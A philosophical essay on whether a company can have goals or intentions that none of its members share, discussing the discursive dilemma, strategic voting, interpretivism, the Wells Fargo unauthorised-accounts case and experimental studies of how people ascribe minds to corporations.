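Suppose instead that two yeses are not enough. When a claim gets two yeses, the group must then accept the opposite claim, which has one supporter, so one yes must be enough. If each worker accepts only one reason, and each a different one, the group accepts all three reasons. The sacrifice must again pass with no votes, which leads to the same contradiction.

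A group has to give up at least one of the conditions. A company's choice matters a good deal, because some options leave it with no view that its members lack.

The group could leave some questions unanswered. With *k* questions, requiring a majority of more than (*k* − 1)/*k* guarantees consistency. The three workers have four questions, so they would need more than three-quarters, which means unanimity. They would reject the sacrifice, and the group would have no opinion about the danger, the measure or the loss. List and Pettit dismiss this solution because the group would often fail to reach a view. Yet a board that works by consensus may be in this state, having agreed on what to do but not on the reasons.

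Real groups also don't always contain every possible mixture of opinions. If the members can be arranged in a line so that, on every question, those who say yes all stand on one side of those who say no, majority voting gives consistent results that match the views of the person in the middle. The workers cannot line up like this because each is the only one to reject one of the reasons, so each would have to stand at an end, and a line has only two. List and Pettit see no good reason to expect such a line even in fairly conformist groups, such as expert panels. They may underestimate how alike directors can become when the same chief executive has chosen most of them.

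The requirement to give every member's judgment equal weight suits companies worst of all the conditions. List and Pettit defend it partly on democratic grounds and partly because a group that ignores some members loses what those members know, but most companies are not democracies. If a chief executive settles every question alone, the company's judgments are consistent because the chief executive's are, and there is no need to look for a separate corporate view.

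But giving members unequal weight does not always remove the gap between the company and its members. Suppose the workers let C decide the question of danger, B the safety measure and A the cost, because each knows most about that subject. Each says yes to their own question, so the company makes the sacrifice without a vote, even though all three oppose it.

List and Pettit prefer to give up systematicity, so that a group may treat some questions differently from others. The premise-based procedure does this by giving priority to the reasons. Another possibility is a distance-based procedure, which chooses the consistent set of answers that departs least from the members' own. The three workers gave twelve answers in total. Accepting all the reasons and the sacrifice would depart from six of those answers, while rejecting the sacrifice and any one of the reasons would depart from only four.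 The distance-based procedure therefore rejects the sacrifice, but it needs a tie-break to decide which reason to reject.

So three workers whose opinions stay the same will make the sacrifice under one procedure and refuse it under another. Group-agent realists, who think that some organised groups have attitudes of their own, conclude that the members' opinions alone cannot explain the group's decision. That is true of the workers' opinions on danger, safety and pay. But an individualist can reply that the workers also have attitudes to the procedure, and that these are part of the explanation.

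### Decisions spread over time

The workers agreed beforehand which reasons would count. Many groups never do, and the members of a majority may vote for a proposal for different reasons. Pettit argues that these groups will still face the dilemma eventually, because earlier decisions limit what they can consistently decide later.

His example is a political party with three members. The first opposes higher taxes and wants to spend more on defence and less elsewhere. The second also opposes higher taxes, but wants to spend less on defence and more elsewhere. The third wants higher taxes and more spending on both. Each member's budget could balance. In March the party votes two to one to promise not to raise taxes, and in June it votes two to one to promise more spending on defence. If it votes in September on other spending, two of the three will favour an increase, and the party will have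 promised to spend more on everything without raising taxes.

Pettit says that the inconsistency would make the party "a laughing-stock", and that it could no longer claim to be serious about its purpose. The party might occasionally avoid the inconsistency by withdrawing an earlier promise, but if it did so every time, nobody would take its promises seriously. So it must at least sometimes let past decisions determine new ones, even when most members would now prefer something else.

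This may exaggerate how much consistency a group needs to survive. The British Labour Party kept its constitutional commitment to common ownership long after it had stopped acting on it, and won elections during that time. Pettit allows that groups sometimes live with a contradiction, whether openly or not. Companies are under more pressure to be consistent in some areas than in others, because lenders and suppliers plan around what a company has told them. If the kettle company has promised its bank to cut costs and its customers not to raise prices, it may have little choice but to use a cheaper switch, whatever its directors now think of it.

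When a board makes decisions over time, it also doesn't need to vote separately on reasons. The directors who made the promise to the bank may have left before the switch became an issue. There may be no current director who voted for all the commitments that together require the switch.

### What the group intends and what its members intend

Suppose the workers use the premise-based procedure. Pettit concludes that the group then judges that it should make the sacrifice, although every member judges that it should not. Because the group will act on that judgment, he thinks it also has an intention. Once the votes on the reasons are in, the chair can announce that "our intention is fixed", even though no worker at that moment intends the group to give up the pay rise. The workers will form intentions to carry out the decision, but Pettit regards these as effects of the group's intention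 rather than as what constitutes it.

The example is a counterexample to one simple version of individualism. Anthony Quinton held that saying a group believes or intends something is a metaphorical way of saying that all or most of its members do. None of the workers believes in the sacrifice, so a statement that the group believes in it cannot be about most of them. Bratman's account of shared intention does not cover the case either. He requires each person to intend that they do the thing together, partly because the others intend it too, and all of them to know this. When the chair speaks, nobody yet has that intention.

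More sophisticated individualists can reply that the workers did intend to follow the procedure, and that each knew it might lead to a decision they opposed. They could add that each had a conditional intention to give up the pay rise if the votes came out that way, and that these intentions, together with the votes, account for everything that happens next. Pettit accepts much of this. He agrees that if the members of two groups made the same judgments and were equally willing to accept the same procedure, the groups would also share the same judgments and intentions. He denies only that this makes a group's intention identical to any intention of its members.

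Pettit has a further reason for crediting the group with a mind, one that French's account lacked. On his view, something has beliefs and intentions if it forms, revises and acts on them in ways that make sense together, at least under favourable conditions. The workers' company can do this. If the workers learned that the safety measure was useless and voted again on whether it would work, the company would no longer have a reason for the sacrifice and would cancel it.

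Pettit contrasts such groups with the public as it appears in opinion polls. A poll may find majorities for lower taxes, more defence spending and more spending on everything else. A political party that took all these positions would owe us an explanation for contradicting itself, but we would not accuse the public of contradiction, because nobody undertook to make the poll answers consistent. Pettit therefore thinks organised groups can be persons as well as agents, though persons of a "bloodless, bounded, and crudely robotic variety", with no perceptions or memories of their own.

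If Pettit is right, a company can adopt a plan that no member favours or yet intends to carry out. But somebody may soon have that intention, because a company acts only through people. The pay rise can't be withheld until somebody intends to withhold it, and that person may be a payroll clerk who has no opinion about electrical safety. Once the clerk acts, somebody has intended the result, even though nobody believed in the company's reasons for it.

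The procedure also produces intentions only about what it was set up to decide. The kettle directors' votes commit the company to shipping the batch but not to starting fires, which would be no more an aim of the company than of the directors.

### Strategic voting

The example so far assumes that the workers vote honestly. Moen argues that members of real groups often have a motive to vote dishonestly, and that the group's apparent independence disappears when they do. A, for example, thinks that the safety measure would not work. Under the premise-based procedure, A's honest votes about the danger and the cost help bring about a sacrifice that A opposes. Each reason has only a one-vote majority, so A can prevent the sacrifice by giving one dishonest answer.

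| Question | Everyone votes honestly | A pretends that the danger is not serious |
|---|---|---|
| Serious danger? | Yes, 2–1 | No, 2–1 |
| Effective measure? | Yes, 2–1 | Yes, 2–1 |
| Bearable loss? | Yes, 2–1 | Yes, 2–1 |
| Result | Make the sacrifice | Keep the pay rise |

B and C could do the same. None of them needs to know how the others will vote, since an extra no can never help the proposal pass. If all three vote no on everything, they will keep their pay rise. They will also have put on record that the danger is slight, the measure is useless and they cannot afford it, even though, for each statement, two of the three workers think it is false.

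Moen describes a similar case in which a committee must decide whether to give an academic a permanent post. The candidate has to be both a good researcher and a good teacher, and the members' opinions on these two points follow the same pattern as the judges' opinions. If the members care most about the outcome, their votes lead to the candidate's rejection under the premise-based, conclusion-based and distance-based procedures. If they care most about which reasons the committee endorses, the candidate succeeds under all three. The choice of procedure was supposed to give the group a view of its own, but in this case the result depends on what the members care about and is the same under each procedure.

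This is a serious problem for the claim that we need group minds to explain what groups do, but less of one for the claim that a group can decide on something no member favours. If the three workers care most about getting the reasons right, they have no motive to lie under the premise-based procedure, and their honest votes commit the company to a sacrifice that each thinks is a mistake. Moen can fairly say that the members are still in control, but they have used that control to reach a decision none of them supports.

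Strategic voting can also give a group a belief that none of its members holds. In another of Moen's examples, all three members of a political party accept that greenhouse gas emissions cause global warming. Two of them oppose cutting emissions, and the party has to give reasons for its policy, so they also vote against the scientific claim. The party then denies something that all three know to be true. Moen (2019), in *Redundant Group Agency*, had already argued that such cases make it unhelpful to treat a group as an agent, because we expect agents to believe what the available evidence supports. The individualist seems to have the better explanation here, since we have to look at the members and their motives to understand the party's denial. If a company's board did the same with a safety report, investigators could identify a dishonest member without assuming that the company has a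 mind of its own.

Realists have tried to show that members can have good reasons to vote honestly. List and Pettit suggest choosing a procedure that suits what members already care about, for instance by letting those who care about the outcome vote on it directly. This removes the motive to lie, but Moen points out that it also gives the members what they want, so the group has no view independent of theirs. List and Pettit also suggest changing what members care about, by creating a culture in which people approve of honest voting and disapprove of dishonest voting. Moen replies that members would need to know one another's real opinions and disapprove of lies that get most of them the result they prefer.

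A better voting rule alone will not solve the problem. Dietrich and List proved that, under fairly modest conditions, every rule except dictatorship will sometimes let a person change the result by voting dishonestly. The proof shows only that these opportunities exist, so a group can still vote honestly if its members don't want to take them.

Realists could also point out that strategic voting is a much smaller threat to their view when a company decides on the reasons and the outcome at separate meetings. When the vote on pay is minutes away, A can easily see that admitting the danger will cost money. But a director who votes on a cost target in March may have no idea that it will rule out a particular switch in September, and so has no reason to vote dishonestly to save the switch.

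### How often companies decide this way

Pettit and Moen both base their arguments on hypothetical votes rather than the minutes of board meetings. Their examples show that a company could do something all its directors oppose, but not how often this happens.

Boards probably face few cases exactly like the pay example. They usually vote on a resolution, such as one to buy a factory, and not on each reason for it. Under this conclusion-based procedure, a company will not adopt a resolution that every director votes against. Directors also talk to each other. If the three workers discovered after the count that none of them wanted the sacrifice, they would very likely reopen the question.

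According to Moen, Pettit has come to favour dealing with inconsistent votes through a discussion in which the members learn how everyone voted, discuss which answer to change and vote again. List and Pettit see these members as parts of a group mind reflecting on its own views, while Moen sees them as individuals bargaining over an outcome. The bargaining explanation seems sufficient for a small board, particularly if the directors reach a result that most of them can accept.

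Pettit also concedes that every member of a large organisation cannot realistically have an equal vote. He thinks people can endorse a decision without voting if they could leave or object and choose not to. This lets the theory cover companies that delegate most decisions to officers and committees, but it makes the members' endorsement rather weak. A warehouse worker who stays in the job because the rent is due has done little to endorse the board's plans.

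A group is more likely to decide on each reason separately when someone else has told it what it must consider. Pettit mentions promotions committees, bodies that award prizes or contracts, trusts that follow written instructions, and companies whose shareholders have endorsed certain policies. Companies also divide such decisions among departments. Suppose the kettle company must buy from any supplier that passes its tests for quality, price and delivery. An engineer approves the quality of a new switch but doubts that it will arrive on time. The warehouse manager is satisfied about delivery but thinks the price is too high, and the accountant, who has approved the price, has heard bad reports about the quality. The company orders the switch, although all three would have said no if asked whether it should.

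## Wanting as a pattern in what a company does

French and Pettit look for a company's aims in its decisions, but companies also do things that nobody decides. Nobody at the kettle company ever discusses in a meeting whether the complaints system should keep closing messages about fire. If the company wants to hide those complaints, the evidence must be in what it does. Interpretivists think we should look for anyone's aims there, including a human being's. On their view, something has a goal if treating it as having that goal is the best way to explain and predict what it does.

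### From chess computers to companies

The philosopher Daniel Dennett, who developed the best-known form of interpretivism, distinguishes three "stances" that people can take to predict what something will do. From the physical stance, they apply the laws of nature to what it is made of. From the design stance, they assume that it will work as its designer intended, as when someone expects an alarm clock to ring at seven. From the intentional stance, they work out what it would want and believe in its situation, and expect it to act accordingly. Someone playing against a chess computer cannot trace the current through its circuits and has probably never seen its program, but can predict many of its moves by assuming that it wants to win and knows the rules.

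Dennett thinks that anything people can reliably predict in this way has beliefs and goals, and that there is no further question about whether it *really* has them. He calls such things "true believers". The philosopher Deborah Tollefsen (2002) argues in *Organizations as true believers* that corporations are among them.

Tollefsen's own version requires more than successful prediction. In *Interpreting Organizations*, she argues that an agent needs a "rational point of view", from which it deliberates and which carries authority and responsibility. A purchasing manager at the kettle company adopts such a point of view when asking which supplier the company should use given its budget and promises, regardless of the manager's own preference. The organisations she discusses in her later book, *Groups as Agents*, have a structure and a way of making decisions, and continue to exist when their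 members change.

Interpretivism offers another way for a company to want something that no employee wants. Pettit's three workers had to vote on their reasons before their company could have an aim they all rejected. For an interpretivist, though, a company has a goal if that goal fits its conduct better than any rival account does, whatever its employees have in mind.

### Useful talk and true talk

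An individualist may find it useful to talk about a company's goals and still deny that the company has any. Pettit (2014), in *Group Agents are not Expressive, Pragmatic or Theoretical Fictions*, rejects three versions of this position. In the first, group agency is a metaphor. In the second, it is a convenient way of referring to the agency of particular people, such as the group's representative. In the third, a theory of social life could do without group agents.

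Pettit credits the three workers' company with a mind mainly because it can form, revise and act on its attitudes coherently. In a passage that Roth (2014) quotes in *Indispensability, the discursive dilemma, and groups with minds of their own*, Pettit adds that there is no reason to dismiss these signs of agency as mere appearances.

If he is right, people can be mistaken about what a company wants. Suppose a competitor thinks the kettle company wants to dominate the hotel trade, and so expects it to cut its prices when challenged. If the company instead raises its prices and leaves the trade, the competitor was wrong about what the company wanted, and did not just choose a poor figure of speech.

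According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality*, successful predictions of what groups do are evidence, but not proof, that such claims are literally true, because false theories sometimes predict well too. For example, astronomers predicted eclipses while believing that the sun went round the earth. A claim about a group could also be true because of facts about its members, without any group mind. Pettit therefore needs the discursive dilemma as well as successful predictions.

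### Three tests of a company's goal

An interpretivist needs a way to tell a company's goal from an individual's goal, a habit or a side effect. One test is whether the conduct persists when the company replaces its staff. If it stops as soon as a certain manager leaves, the goal was probably the manager's. Another is whether the company finds a different means when something blocks the usual one, since a habit tends to fail when circumstances change. A third is whether the conduct stops when it no longer serves the supposed goal. If a company hides complaints to protect its sales, we would expect it to stop hiding them once it has withdrawn the kettle.

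The kettle company's complaints system passes the first test, because it has outlasted the manager who set it up. It fails the others, because nobody updates it when messages about "flames" get through, and it would keep closing messages about fire even if the company stopped making kettles. An interpretivist should conclude that the company does not want to hide the complaints, although a former manager did.

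No single test is enough. A river that meets a fallen tree also finds another way round.

### The Wells Fargo accounts

In September 2016 the American bank Wells Fargo agreed to pay $185 million in penalties to two federal regulators and the authorities in Los Angeles. According to Mondaq's *Summary of the Report of the Independent Directors of Wells Fargo*, the allegation was that thousands of employees had opened accounts and issued credit cards without customers' knowledge, in order to meet sales goals and earn rewards. The Los Angeles Times' *Wells Fargo sales practices report* puts the number of unauthorised accounts at up to 2.1 million. One regulator, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, counted 1,534,280 deposit accounts that customers may not have authorised and that employees may have funded by moving customers' money without permission.

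The bank's independent directors then commissioned an investigation, for which lawyers conducted 100 interviews and searched more than 35 million documents. The directors published the results as Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017). Bloxham (2017), in *Here's How Wells Fargo's Board Of Directors Just Failed Customers*, objected that the report largely ignored the board's central role. The directors had a stake in how they divided the blame, so their figures are probably more reliable than their verdicts on particular executives.

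The misconduct outlasted most of the people involved, partly because employees who moved to new branches took their methods with them. In the bank's retail division, annual staff turnover never fell below 30% between 2011 and 2015, and it reached 41% in the year to October 2012. The bank also dismissed about 5,300 people for sales violations between January 2011 and March 2016. But Carrie Tolstedt ran the division from 2007 until July 2016, and John Stumpf was chief executive for almost the same period. The turnover shows that the pattern did not depend on particular bankers, but it may still have depended on Tolstedt and Stumpf.

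Employees also found new means when the bank blocked old ones. The bank began tracking how many new accounts had money in them, and at one time a banker needed a $100 deposit to get credit for a sale. Some bankers moved money into the new account from another account, or deposited their own money and took it out again. When the bank surveyed customers, some employees entered false phone numbers so the bank couldn't reach anyone who might give a poor score. One branch lost at least 192 customers' numbers this way.

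Such persistence suggests a goal, but not necessarily the bank's, because the employees were getting around obstacles that the bank had put there. Anyone who thinks the bank wanted false accounts has to explain why it kept making them harder to open.

If false accounts were a means of meeting sales targets, there should be fewer of them when the targets are easier to meet. The division raised its targets until 2013 and then reduced them slightly. Wells Fargo's directors give these figures:

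| Measure | Early figure | Worst figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allegations of sales misconduct, per quarter | 288 (mid-2007) | 1,469 (late 2013) | 958 (early 2016) |
| Resulting dismissals and resignations, per quarter | 61 (mid-2007) | 447 (late 2013) | 162 (early 2016) |
| Share of new accounts with money in them | About 90% (2005) | Below 80% (2012) | Above 95% (2016) |

The figures change in the expected direction, but the targets were not the only cause. The bank watched its staff more closely after newspaper articles exposed the misconduct in Los Angeles in 2013, and people who fear discovery will open fewer false accounts whatever their targets are. The misconduct figures also end before the bank abolished the targets in October 2016, so they cannot show what happened once false accounts no longer helped anyone meet a target.

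### Goal or by-product

The idea that the bank had a goal of creating false accounts fits these facts badly. Customers paid no fees on the vast majority of the accounts that never received any money, and the bank generally closed those accounts within 60 to 90 days. Low-quality accounts cost the bank more than they earned and barely improved its reported "cross-sell" figure, a measure of how many products customers held. Leaving out the empty accounts would have reduced that figure from 6.16 to 6.14 at the end of 2013.

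A goal of high sales, with false accounts as a by-product, fits the bank's conduct much better. False accounts helped bankers and branches reach their targets, and senior managers feared that stricter checks would also discourage genuine sales. Several witnesses recalled that Matthew Raphaelson, who set the targets under Tolstedt, thought it acceptable to sell ten poor accounts to get one good one. Managers called the poor accounts "slippage" and regarded them as a normal part of doing business. Each year's target was based on the previous year's sales, so junk accounts made the next target harder to meet honestly, which encouraged more of them.

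The kettle company's thin carton was a by-product too, but nobody there knew about the loose switches. At Wells Fargo, regional managers repeatedly told their superiors about the effects of the targets. "Slippage" included accounts that customers had agreed to and never used, so managers could tolerate it without tolerating fraud. But Raphaelson also heard repeated complaints that the targets led to unauthorised accounts. Someone who carries on after such warnings may, like Anscombe's man at the pump, know what will happen without aiming at it.

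Wells Fargo is therefore a poor example of a company wanting what no employee wants. Tolstedt and Stumpf wanted high sales, and so did the bank. The bankers who opened false accounts did so on purpose, usually to reach a target. If the by-product interpretation is right, the employees intended something that the company did not.

### A causal definition of a group agent

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, turn the interpretivist idea into mathematics. They begin with a single agent. Let *c* stand for the circumstances, including everyone else's way of behaving, and let *U* be a utility function, which gives each outcome a score. A policy *s* is a best response if no alternative policy *s′* has a higher expected score:

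E[*U* | *s*, *c*] ≥ E[*U* | *s′*, *c*] for every *s′*.

Something counts as an agent with utility *U* if its policy is a best response in *every* possible *c*. So it must be ready to change its behaviour when circumstances change, as the second and third tests also require. The definition allows other standards of rationality in place of best response.

For a group, Jørgensen and colleagues compare two causal models. The detailed model includes the members separately, and the simple one replaces them with a single agent. The simple model is a valid abstraction if the following holds for every intervention *y* that it is meant to cover, such as a change in the members' preferences:

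translation of (the outcome of *y* in the detailed model) = outcome of (the translation of *y*) in the simple model.

The group counts as one agent if, after every such change to its members, the probabilities of what it does match those for the imagined single agent after the corresponding change.

Jørgensen and colleagues give a small example of a learning program with two parts. The "actor" chooses whichever action the "critic" scores highest, and the critic only adjusts its scores to match the rewards that actions bring. Neither part has reward as its objective, but Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the pair counts as a single agent that maximises reward.

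A company could work in the same way. Suppose the kettle company pays its designer according to the profit an analyst forecasts for the design, and pays the analyst only for accuracy. The designer wants high forecasts and the analyst wants correct ones, and neither cares about the company's profit. As long as the analyst forecasts every possible design correctly, the company will make the most profitable kettle. If copper becomes expensive, the forecasts will change and the designer will use less of it. Presumably somebody who wanted profits set up this arrangement, but if that person left, the arrangement would keep adapting, unlike the complaints system. It passes all three tests, so the kettle company is a much better candidate than Wells Fargo for a company with a goal that no employee has.

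Jørgensen and colleagues also simulated five countries in which a total of 1,000 citizens voted on how much to pollute. They changed the citizens' preferences and tried to predict the results by treating each country as one agent. Compared with assuming that nothing would change, this reduced the prediction error by 88.6% when the median vote decided, and by 95.0% under a more elaborate voting system. When a randomly chosen citizen decided, it increased the error by 9.3%. How well a group resembles an agent therefore depends on how it combines its members' preferences.

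The comparison is fairly easy to win because the rival prediction ignored the intervention. The simulation does not show that treating countries as agents works better than a good account of their citizens, whose choices generated the results. Jørgensen and colleagues say that they preferred simplicity to realism, and that agency may involve more than rational, goal-directed behaviour. Their definition leaves out deliberation, which Tollefsen considers central. It would also be hard to apply to a real company, since nobody has a complete model of how its employees would act in every situation.

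### Thermostats, markets and gods

Interpretivism may imply that too many things have goals. We can predict what a thermostat will do by saying that it wants the room to be at 20 degrees. Dennett is willing to attribute very simple beliefs and goals to thermostats. Those who disagree can insist that we attribute goals to something only when this works better than other ways of predicting its behavior. Someone who knows that a metal strip bends as it warms can predict what the thermostat will do without mentioning wants. No similarly simple mechanism explains everything a company might do to keep a large customer.

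Markets are a harder case, because nobody can predict them from a simple mechanism either. Jørgensen and colleagues include a market of buyers and sellers among the groups we might intuitively call collective agents. List and Pettit count commercial firms as agents, but not markets. Roth suggests that their reason is partly practical, since people can resent a firm, protest to it or threaten it. Tollefsen's condition also excludes markets, because nobody deliberates on behalf of the copper market. These restrictions seem sensible, but they mean that successful prediction is no longer enough to count a group as an agent.

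*Can Fictional Superhuman Agents have Mental States?* (2017) raises the possibility that if groups have mental states because people ordinarily speak as if they do, then gods and other superhuman agents have them too. This is a good objection to relying on ordinary speech alone. It is a weaker objection to an argument from prediction, because a fictional god does nothing for us to predict, and what its worshippers do depends on their own beliefs.

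### When individual incentives explain as much

The Wells Fargo case also shows how much we can explain without mentioning the bank's goals. In early 2012, a banker who made about nine qualifying sales a day could earn a quarterly bonus of $250, and one who made thirteen could earn $800. Employees who admitted misconduct blamed pressure from their managers more often than the bonuses, and many feared for their jobs. The bonuses and the pressure explain details that the bank's goal does not. For example, in every year from 2008, accounts opened in January, when the bank ran a sales campaign with higher daily targets, were less likely to have money in them than accounts opened in an average month.

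Strategic voting, as Moen describes it, is another case in which we have to look at the members to predict the group. Roth adds that arguments from explanation are only as strong as the theory they rely on. Social science has no theory of group minds as well established as the best theories in physics, and individualist theories compete with the ones it has. We also don't need to suppose that a puppet has a mind if we know about the puppeteer, and the same may be true of a group under a dominant leader. Tolstedt was such a leader to some extent, since she resisted changes to the sales targets for years, but she did not tell anyone to open false accounts.

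An interpretivist can accept all of this and still say that the bank wanted high sales. Dennett would say that a chess computer wants to win, even though a full account of its circuits would explain every move. The goal is a pattern in what the circuits do, and someone who overlooks it will find the next move much harder to predict. Similarly, a competitor who had never heard of Tolstedt could have predicted that Wells Fargo would resist lower targets. *Collective intentionality and the social sciences* (Tollefsen, 2002) argues that social scientists have good reasons to accept explanations at this level.

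This reply makes the best interpretation depend partly on how much the interpreter knows. It also weakens the claim that group minds exist, because if a goal is only a tool for prediction, it can be useful even when nothing has that goal. Roth notices this problem when he finds it awkward that List and Pettit, who are realists, rely on Dennett.

Sometimes it is not useful to interpret a company as wanting something. *Organizations as Actors* (2020) describes how large organisations suffer from conflicting priorities and agents who do not do what their principals want. When departments work against one another, it may be easier to predict each one separately.

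### Rival interpretations

The same conduct can fit more than one goal. Wells Fargo's personnel department had a lot of information about sales misconduct but no way to put it together, and the lawyers and auditors mostly dealt with cases one at a time. In May 2015 a board committee asked for the total number of dismissals in the retail division, and the presentation it received mentioned only 230. The bank could have wanted high sales and been badly organised, or it could also have wanted not to know how it was getting them. The directors blamed Tolstedt and her risk officer for much of the concealment, but the separate departments would have made the problem hard to see anyway.

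The mathematics has the same difficulty. If a utility function gives every outcome the same score, every policy is a best response, so anything counts as an agent with that function. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore define a "non-trivial" agent as one whose behaviour differs between at least two sets of circumstances. This excludes a rock, but something that varied its behaviour pointlessly would still qualify, because it can be described as an agent that is indifferent to everything. An interpreter has to rule out such goals on other grounds, for instance that attributing them doesn't help predict behaviour.

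Experiments can help decide between some of the remaining candidate goals. If Wells Fargo had given its board complete figures and kept its targets, the theory that it wanted ignorance would be much less plausible. If no possible evidence would favour one interpretation, an interpretivist may say that there is no fact about which goal the company has. People's motives can be unclear in the same way, and we don't conclude that they have none. But that comparison is less reassuring in court, where a prosecutor has to prove an intent to do something in particular.

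Velasquez has a more basic objection, which Fourie (2026) summarises in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*. In his later work, Velasquez distinguishes intentions that literally exist in a person's conscious mind from "as-if" intentions, which we ascribe to a group by analogy or because the law requires it. On this view, a company could pass every behavioural test and still only act as if it wanted something. Dennett would answer that even for humans, wanting something means being predictable in the right way. Anyone who thinks a want has to exist in a conscious mind will reply that being predictable is not enough.

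## Whether wanting requires feeling

Critics such as Velasquez accept that a company can behave as if it wanted something, but think it has no subject who feels the want or could at least become aware of it. Group-agent realists reply that a state is an intention because of what it does, whether or not anyone feels anything.

Some critics say that only conscious things can have intentions. Others accept that something unconscious could have intentions, but say that nobody could properly blame it for them. If only the claim about blame is right, the kettle company could still want to hide its defect.

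### Intentions outside awareness

People are unaware of most of their intentions most of the time. A manager who intends to catch Friday's train to Leeds still intends to catch it while asleep on Wednesday. The philosopher John Searle therefore required only that a mental state be the kind that could become conscious. The manager's intention meets this requirement because the manager can wake up and think about the train. The kettle company's plan to keep quiet about the switch can also become conscious, but only as the thought of a director or a clerk.

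Searle's reason was that behaviour doesn't settle exactly what someone wants. Someone who has never heard of hydrogen can want water without wanting H2O, but anything they do to get one will also get them the other. Searle thought that only a connection to consciousness could determine which of the two they want. The water example is a more precise form of the problem that the same conduct can fit several goals.

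Companies have a partial answer, because they put their aims into words. If the board resolves to "keep the switch problem quiet until the new model is on sale", the minutes record the aim under one description rather than another. Searle could reply that the minutes mean something only because conscious people read and write them. That seems true, but it shows only that a company's intentions depend on conscious people, not that any of those people must share them. In Pettit's example, all three workers understood the decision, though none of them favoured it.

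### What sounds natural to say about a company

Philosophers on both sides appeal to what people ordinarily say, and researchers have tested this experimentally since 2008. Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz asked people to rate ten sentences about an imaginary firm, Acme Corp., from 1 ("sounds weird") to 7 ("sounds natural"). Five sentences said that Acme believed, intended, wanted, knew or had decided something. The other five said that it had experiences such as great joy, excruciating pain or a vivid image of a purple square. Sytsma and Machery report in *How to study Folk Intuitions about Phenomenal Consciousness* that the average ratings ranged from 5.2 to 6.6 for the first five sentences and from 2.1 to 4.7 for the others.

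Knobe and Prinz concluded that people are willing to credit companies with mental states, but not with phenomenally conscious ones, meaning states that feel like something to be in, such as pain. They also asked whether a chair that a sorceress had given a mind could feel happy or sad. The average answer was 5.6 for the chair and 1.8 for the company Acme. People evidently think something without a human body can have feelings, so Knobe and Prinz suggested that people deny feelings to companies because companies are made up of other agents.

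Sytsma and Machery's simpler explanation is that companies cannot do what joyful or depressed people do, such as smile or lose sleep. When they asked 22 students about Acme's behaviour, "is building a new factory" scored 6.7, while "has insomnia" scored 2.0 and "is eating a burrito with hot sauce" scored 1.2. People might therefore reject "Acme is getting depressed" without any view about consciousness. The enchanted chair also fits this explanation, since readers can easily imagine it behaving happily.

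Knobe and Prinz had tried to isolate feeling by comparing sentences about the same emotion with and without that word. But their sentences also differed in whether they said what the emotion was about. Sytsma and Machery switched this around with 51 students:

| Sentence about Acme | Study | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| "is upset about the court's recent ruling" | Knobe and Prinz | 5.3 |
| "is feeling upset" | Knobe and Prinz | 1.9 |
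| "is feeling upset about the court's recent ruling" | Sytsma and Machery | 3.9 |
| "is upset" | Sytsma and Machery | 3.0 |

In each study, the sentence that mentioned the ruling got the higher rating, whether or not it contained "feeling", although the difference in Sytsma and Machery's study narrowly missed statistical significance. Together, the four ratings are consistent with "feeling" also having some effect, but they come from different groups of people.

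Arico (2010), in *Folk Psychology, Consciousness, and Context Effects*, tested sentences with and without the word "feeling", and with and without saying what the state was about. The sentences covered twelve states and a range of organisations, and each was compared with the same sentence about an individual. The word "feeling" made no significant difference. Saying what the state was about made sentences about groups sound much more natural, but had no significant effect on sentences about individuals. Readers may need the extra words to work out what it would be like for McDonald's to be upset, whereas they already know what an upset person is like. Arico also considers the possibility that the extra words encourage people to use "feeling" more loosely. "The Giants felt proud after they won the Super Bowl" may sound fine because nobody takes it to describe a single feeling belonging to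 the whole team.

These criticisms weaken the evidence that people think companies have no feelings, but they do not affect the finding about intentions and wants. Sytsma and Machery's own students rated "intends to release a new product this January" 6.5 and "wants to change its corporate image" 6.1.

### Whether people mean the company or its members

A sentence can sound natural without anyone taking it literally, so "Acme wants a new image" might still be shorthand for what its managers want.

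*The Neural Bases of Directed and Spontaneous Mental State Attributions* (Jenkins, Dodell-Feder and colleagues, 2014) tested this more directly, using eight short stories given to 116 students and faculty members outside a Yale dining hall. In four of the stories, a group could have a mental state that none of its members had. In one, some members of a community association love punk and hate classical music, while others love classical and hate punk, so the association chooses classic rock for an event. In another, an organisation builds a space shuttle, but nobody in it works on every part.

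One set of participants judged whether the group had the state, such as whether the association preferred classic rock to every other type of music. A second set judged whether *any* member had it, and a third whether *each* member did. On a scale from 1 ("No") to 7 ("Yes"), participants agreed significantly more that the group had the state than that its members did, and their answers about the group were clearly above the midpoint.

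The other four stories reversed the pattern. In one, the members of a group that campaigns against the death penalty all like history, so they form a historical society with exactly the same membership. People were much less willing to say that the society wanted to fight the death penalty than that its members did. This is a problem for the view that a group's wants are just whatever its members all want.

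The experiment bears closely on whether a company can want something that no employee wants, and it suggests that many people would find the idea intelligible. But each participant answered only one type of question, so although the averages differ, nobody had to say both that the association preferred classic rock and that no member did. Someone asked both questions might have explained that the association "preferred" it only in the sense of choosing it. The shuttle story is also about knowing how to do something, which is easier to divide among people than a want.

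On the other side, Phelan, Arico and Nichols (2013) argue in *Thinking things and feeling things* that people generally understand such sentences to be about various members of the group. Reuter reports in *Experimental Philosophy of Consciousness* that the three asked participants to replace the group's name with a pronoun, and that participants were more likely to choose a plural one when the sentence described a mental state. This was equally true of thoughts and feelings. But the choice of "they" is rather indirect evidence, since many English speakers call a company "they" even when discussing its debts. The stories about classic rock and the historical society seem to be better evidence, because in them the group's wants differ from its members' wants.

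In a second experiment, Jenkins and colleagues scanned the brains of 19 people as they read statements about individuals, companies and inanimate things. One version said that a man named George Hailwood was sure rutabaga production was falling, another said the same of United Food Corp., and a third reported only the statistics. Three brain regions that are active when people think about other people's minds responded more to the man and the company than to the statistics. None of these regions showed a significant difference between the man and the company.

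The result was the same when participants read no words for mental states and simply predicted behaviour, such as whether Hailwood or the company would recall contaminated asparagus or cover up the incident. Jenkins and colleagues acknowledge that people reading about the company may have been thinking of its members. With only 19 participants, the scans could also have missed a modest difference. Even a perfect match in the scans would show only that people use the same mental processes to think about companies and individuals.

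### Anger without sympathy

In four experiments, Rai and Diermeier (2015), in *Corporations are Cyborgs*, found that people saw companies as capable of having intentions but not of feeling pain. Participants were angry at companies that did wrong but had little sympathy for companies that were wronged. The belief that companies can't feel helped to explain this lack of sympathy.

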